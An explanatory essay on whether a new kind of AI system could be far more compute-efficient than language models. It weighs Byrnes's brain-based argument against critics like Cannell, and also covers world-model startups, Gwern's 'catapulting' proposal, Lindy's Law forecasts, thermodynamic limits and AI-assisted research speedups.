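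Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability that a given amount of computation can reach. It is harder to measure than catch-up progress because it requires knowing how well older methods would have done with today's computation. MIRI's 60-fold figure is a poor guide to frontier progress because a laboratory can't distill a capability that no model has. Catch-up progress is the right measure for estimating how soon many developers will be able to match today's best models, and even the critic's forecast was far above threefold a year.

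If most gains at the frontier depend on scale, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow improvements in methods as well as the growth of training runs. It would also make good designs harder to recognize. The transformer's advantage was less than tenfold in the smallest MIT experiments, and researchers limited to small runs could dismiss a design whose benefits appear only in much larger ones.

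## Will a different kind of system be far more efficient?

Better methods have greatly reduced the computation needed to train language models, mostly within a single basic design. Some researchers expect a different kind of system to improve efficiency by more, and more suddenly. Their main evidence is the brain, which shows that a system can learn from far less text than language models are trained on, but is weaker evidence that such a system would need little computation. By July 2026, companies developing alternatives had raised billions of dollars, but their results were mostly demonstrations in narrow areas.

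### The argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI systems that learn as it does, made one of the boldest forecasts in 2025. He expects a new kind of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to outperforming people at nearly everything in two years or less. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can found and run large companies without help from any other kind of mind. Language models can't, and Byrnes believes that no extra training or added tools will change this.
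2. The learning method people use must be fairly simple. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which also have to describe the rest of the body. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units.
3. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so a simple and powerful learning method is still waiting for someone to find it.
4. A system that used this method would need very little computation. Byrnes guesses less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022.
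5. Once such a system does anything impressive, making it superhuman will take at most about 30 person-years of research.

Byrnes states the first premise as a belief and doesn't defend it. Much of the argument doesn't depend on that premise, since a more efficient method could exist even if language models also learn to run companies.

The fourth premise is a bigger problem. Byrnes's guess comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who runs a marketplace for renting AI chips, gives a much higher estimate of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks a computer would need that much to do the equivalent of the brain's 32 years of learning, at about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second. One of Byrnes's critics uses 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a human lifetime. The table shows how long each amount would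 take on ten Nvidia H100 chips at full speed.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10²² | 23 days |
| Human lifetime, critic's estimate | 3 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Human-level AI, Cannell's low estimate | 10²⁴ | 3 years |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 31 years |
| Human-level AI, Cannell's high estimate | 10²⁶ | 320 years |

Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system if Byrnes is right, but only the largest developers could if Cannell's high estimate is right. For a person to learn with 2 × 10²² FLOP in twenty years, the brain would have to run at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The brain may run at that rate, but its existence doesn't show that it does.

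### Why hasn't anyone found it?

One objection is that a much better method would be so valuable that someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely arrive years after they become possible, but he gives some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, may have a short proof that is hard to find.

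The Riemann Hypothesis is a better comparison than suitcases, which few people were working on. It shows that many clever people can miss a simple answer for a long time, but not that such an answer exists, so Byrnes relies mainly on the cortex as evidence.

Other skeptics note that Mamba and similar designs roughly match the transformer but don't clearly beat it. They conclude that the choice of design matters little and that most gains come from scale. But developers train all these networks in much the same way, by adjusting the weights to predict the next token, so the designs could share a weakness that comes from the training.

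### How suddenly could it arrive?

In a stronger objection, Byrnes's critics accept that a new method may appear but expect its first version to be weak. They think developers would combine it with language models and run it on large clusters long before anyone could train a superhuman system on a handful of chips. One critic points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed years to get from that core idea to today's systems.

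Evolution gives some reason to expect gradual progress. It works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method probably consists of several parts that help on their own. Researchers who found a few of them would have a somewhat better AI, and finding the rest could take years. However, researchers may not find the parts in the order that evolution did, and the ones they find first may not help until the others are in place.

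Byrnes replies that a partial version won't attract attention until it can do something that language models can't. He thinks AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful components, and that only the cortex's method is missing. He also expects such a system to learn mostly by working things out for itself. Language models get close to human level by imitating human text, which he thinks limits how far beyond it they can go. That limit wouldn't apply to a system that reached human level without imitation.

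He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The critic looked at a related program, AlphaGo Zero. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat above the best. That took less than three times as much computation. But the critic thinks comparisons within a single run make progress look too fast, and expects general AI to improve more slowly around the level of top human experts. The critic estimates a gain of 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, surpassing the best human by three standard deviations would take about 300 times as much computation as matching them.

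Whether that would slow anyone down depends on how much computation the new method first needs to reach human level. If it needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, 300 times as much is 6 × 10²⁴, less than DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. A large laboratory could do that almost at once with chips it already has. The critic imagines a first version that needs 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. 300 times that is 9 × 10²⁸, about 9,000 times what V4-Pro's training used. If training runs grew fourfold a year from V4-Pro's scale, they would reach that in six to seven years.

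The dispute is largely about how inefficient the first useful version will be. The transformer's history mildly supports the critics, since its advantage over older networks was modest in small training runs and grew with scale. Byrnes estimates that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody really knows.

### What have the alternatives shown?

Sutskever made a more moderate forecast in his November 2025 interview with Patel. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to improve models but not to transform what AI can do. The scaling laws give him some support. By the original Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in training computation roughly halves the part of the loss that developers can reduce. By the MIT group's estimate, it also roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. Models have improved a lot since the interview, but this doesn't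 test his forecast, because scale alone can't explain the improvement.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also expects scaling to fall short. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (July 2026), an article on the news site Transformer. He objects that a model that has to predict every word or pixel spends effort on details that don't matter. His design, JEPA, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. He hopes it will become what researchers call a world model, a system that learns how the world works so that a machine can predict the results of an action before trying it.

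Transformer describes several companies that are building alternatives.

| Company | Approach | Money raised | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | Over $1 billion | With Meta's V-JEPA 2, an earlier model of this type, a robot moved objects it had never seen |
| World Labs | World models | $1 billion in 2026 | Interactive video scenes with unreliable physics |
| Odyssey | World models | $310 million | Models that its chief executive compares to GPT-2, from 2019 |
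| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning by trial and error, without human examples | Over $1 billion | No product yet |
| Unreasonable Labs | A language model combined with explicit concepts and rules | $13.5 million | A design for a strong, flexible, light sheet |

These results are not evidence of greater efficiency at language or reasoning. V-JEPA 2 comes closest to learning the way LeCun wants, but moving objects is a narrow skill. World models may also need a lot of data that is harder to get than text. Some startups pay people to wear head-mounted cameras and film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Two journalists at Transformer gave Unreasonable Labs' design problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar result that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer.

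David Silver, who founded Ineffable Intelligence, led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, without training on any human games. This shows that trial and error can take a machine beyond what people know, but not that a machine can learn from little experience. As Cannell points out, AlphaZero played far more games of Go than any expert plays in a lifetime. Waymo's self-driving cars have likewise covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while a teenager can pass a driving test after about 50 hours.

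The leading laboratories are hedging too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that human-level AI still needs one or two big new ideas. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new designs.

### Very large networks trained on very little text

A more efficient system might still use neural networks but train them differently, as the essayist Gwern proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He starts from the puzzle that people learn from little data but remember few details, while language models need a lot of data but remember many details.

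Gwern doesn't think sensory experience or the other usual explanations are enough. Children do choose what to learn from, but they may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Training on data from robots hasn't helped models with other tasks. Learning rules that resemble the brain's have worked no better than the standard way of adjusting weights.

Gwern suggests that the difference comes from size and training. The brain has perhaps a thousand times as many connections as GPT-3 has weights, and it learns from far less text. He therefore proposes training a network with trillions of parameters on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of text, using a very high learning rate, so that each training step changes the weights a lot. These large changes keep pushing the network out of solutions that depend on precise weights, as memorized details tend to. He hopes the network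 will eventually reach a solution that works equally well when the weights change slightly, because such solutions tend to apply to new cases. He calls this catapulting. The network would do badly for most of its training and then improve suddenly, and he thinks the same process might explain why children develop in spurts.

Suppose someone trained a dense model with 10 trillion parameters on a billion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/160 of what V4-Pro's training took. But generating each token of an answer would take 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 200 times as much as with V4-Pro. To serve many users, a company would first have to distill the model into a smaller one.

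The Chinchilla formula predicts that this model would perform poorly. With the refitted coefficients, even an infinitely large network trained on a billion tokens would have a loss of about 2.8, compared with about 2.0 for the Chinchilla model. Gwern's proposal works only if the formula doesn't hold for the unusual training.

Kim and colleagues used strong weight decay and Mandal and colleagues varied the learning rate, both small steps toward what Gwern proposes. But Mandal and colleagues' models had only 18 parameters per token of text, compared with 10,000 in the example above. Neither team reported the sudden jump in ability that Gwern predicts. He suggests looking for this jump by training a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then testing it on arithmetic, image classification and examples designed to fool neural networks.

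### Would a new design change the trend?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common argument that human-level AI must be far off if it needs a new kind of system. He estimates the wait for a new system with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the law's usual form, if the current design has lasted t years, the chance that a successor appears within the next x years is x/(t + x).

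The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important invention within nine years and a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to 2010. For an invention as important as deep learning, the formula gives a 25% chance within a little over five years. These dates are about as early as the usual forecasts of people who expect language models to be enough.

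The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer takes more than 27 years, which Alexander doesn't mention. He does say the wait should be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. A rule based on one number can't support a precise forecast, but it does show that the need for a new invention is a poor reason to be confident that human-level AI is decades away.

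Alexander also expects a new design to become useful faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. Large data centers now exist, so a laboratory could quickly train a promising new design at full size.

His last argument is that laboratories have little reason to risk money on something else as long as larger language models keep getting better. If progress stalls, he argues, they will try the alternatives that researchers have already proposed, and progress will resume. He concludes that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even if language models themselves don't sustain it.

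Alexander explains well why an incremental improvement wouldn't change the trend much, but he assumes that a successor will improve at about the same rate as language models. Byrnes expects one that needs a thousandth of the computation. Alexander also assumes that a suitable proposal will be available when laboratories need it. If they have neglected alternatives while scaling was working, the delay could last much longer than the few months he expects.

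### How much room does physics leave?

Even a perfect method has to run on a physical machine. In his 2023 essay, Cannell disputes the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the brain computes very inefficiently. The Landauer limit is central to their dispute. It is the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit of information.

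The limit is k × T × ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, it comes to 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An ordinary logic gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so it loses information. Refrigerating the computer doesn't help, since the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder gates save.

Cannell estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is 34 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, but a synaptic operation handles more than one bit. Cannell quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. On Cannell's figures, an operation at that limit would use 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, enough to erase about 67 bits.

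Cannell objects that no practical machine could reach the minimum energy use, because a real device needs much more energy to work reliably. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in theory use less than this minimum, but he expects them to be slow, bulky and hard to protect from errors. He thinks that although the brain uses far more than the minimum, it is close to the best possible compromise between energy, size and speed, given what biology has to work with.

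The two positions are closer than they sound. The brain may well be half a million times less efficient than the theoretical limit allows, as Yudkowsky says, even if engineers can close only a small part of that gap. Cannell's claim about the brain is harder to support. Gwern notes that ravens and parrots show remarkable intelligence with very small brains, which suggests that evolution didn't find the best design every time. AI developers also don't face the brain's limits on size and power. They can build a factory-sized machine and run it on a whole power station, so they could exceed human ability without matching the brain's efficiency.

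An H100 chip at full speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, seven times Cannell's figure for a synapse. He thinks reproducing one synaptic operation would take around 100 ordinary chip operations, which would make the chip's energy use about 700 times the synapse's.

None of this limits how few operations a better learning method might need. Cannell doubts that a much better one exists, because evolution arrived at similar solutions in several distantly related groups of animals, and researchers have since rediscovered them. But this argument depends on how well evolution and researchers have searched, and it is much less certain than the physics.

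### Could AI systems find the gains themselves?

Language models might help find their own successor. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organization Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that a language model doesn't have to solve continual learning through scale alone. It "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher." He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be hard for models to move beyond the approach that produced them. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two. Byrnes thinks language models will remain useful tools, like a search engine or a programming library.

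Even very capable AI researchers would have to wait for experiments. Suppose testing an idea takes two weeks of programming and two weeks of training on a fixed set of chips. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the total falls from 28 days to about 15, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. A laboratory can do better if its AI systems choose better experiments or find methods that make each experiment need less computation. Gains of the second kind can compound, because the same chips can then test more ideas.

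Cannell makes a similar calculation for an AI system that improves itself by designing and training a successor. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips, which together could do about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He assumes that each new generation takes ten times as much computation as the last. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the next generation would take ten days to train using all of those chips. If it took 10²⁴ FLOP, the next two generations would take about a day together, and the third would take another ten days. The world has more chips now, which shortens these times, but no developer controls more than a fraction of them.

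The calculation leaves out the possibility that each generation of AI systems finds a much more efficient way to train the next. If one generation discovered a method as good as the one Byrnes imagines, the next could take less computation to train. Cannell's bound therefore depends on his belief that no such method exists.

Writing code faster also wouldn't help AI researchers recognize a design that, like the transformer, shows most of its advantage only in large runs. But Byrnes expects a method that already works far better at small scale, which would be much easier to find.
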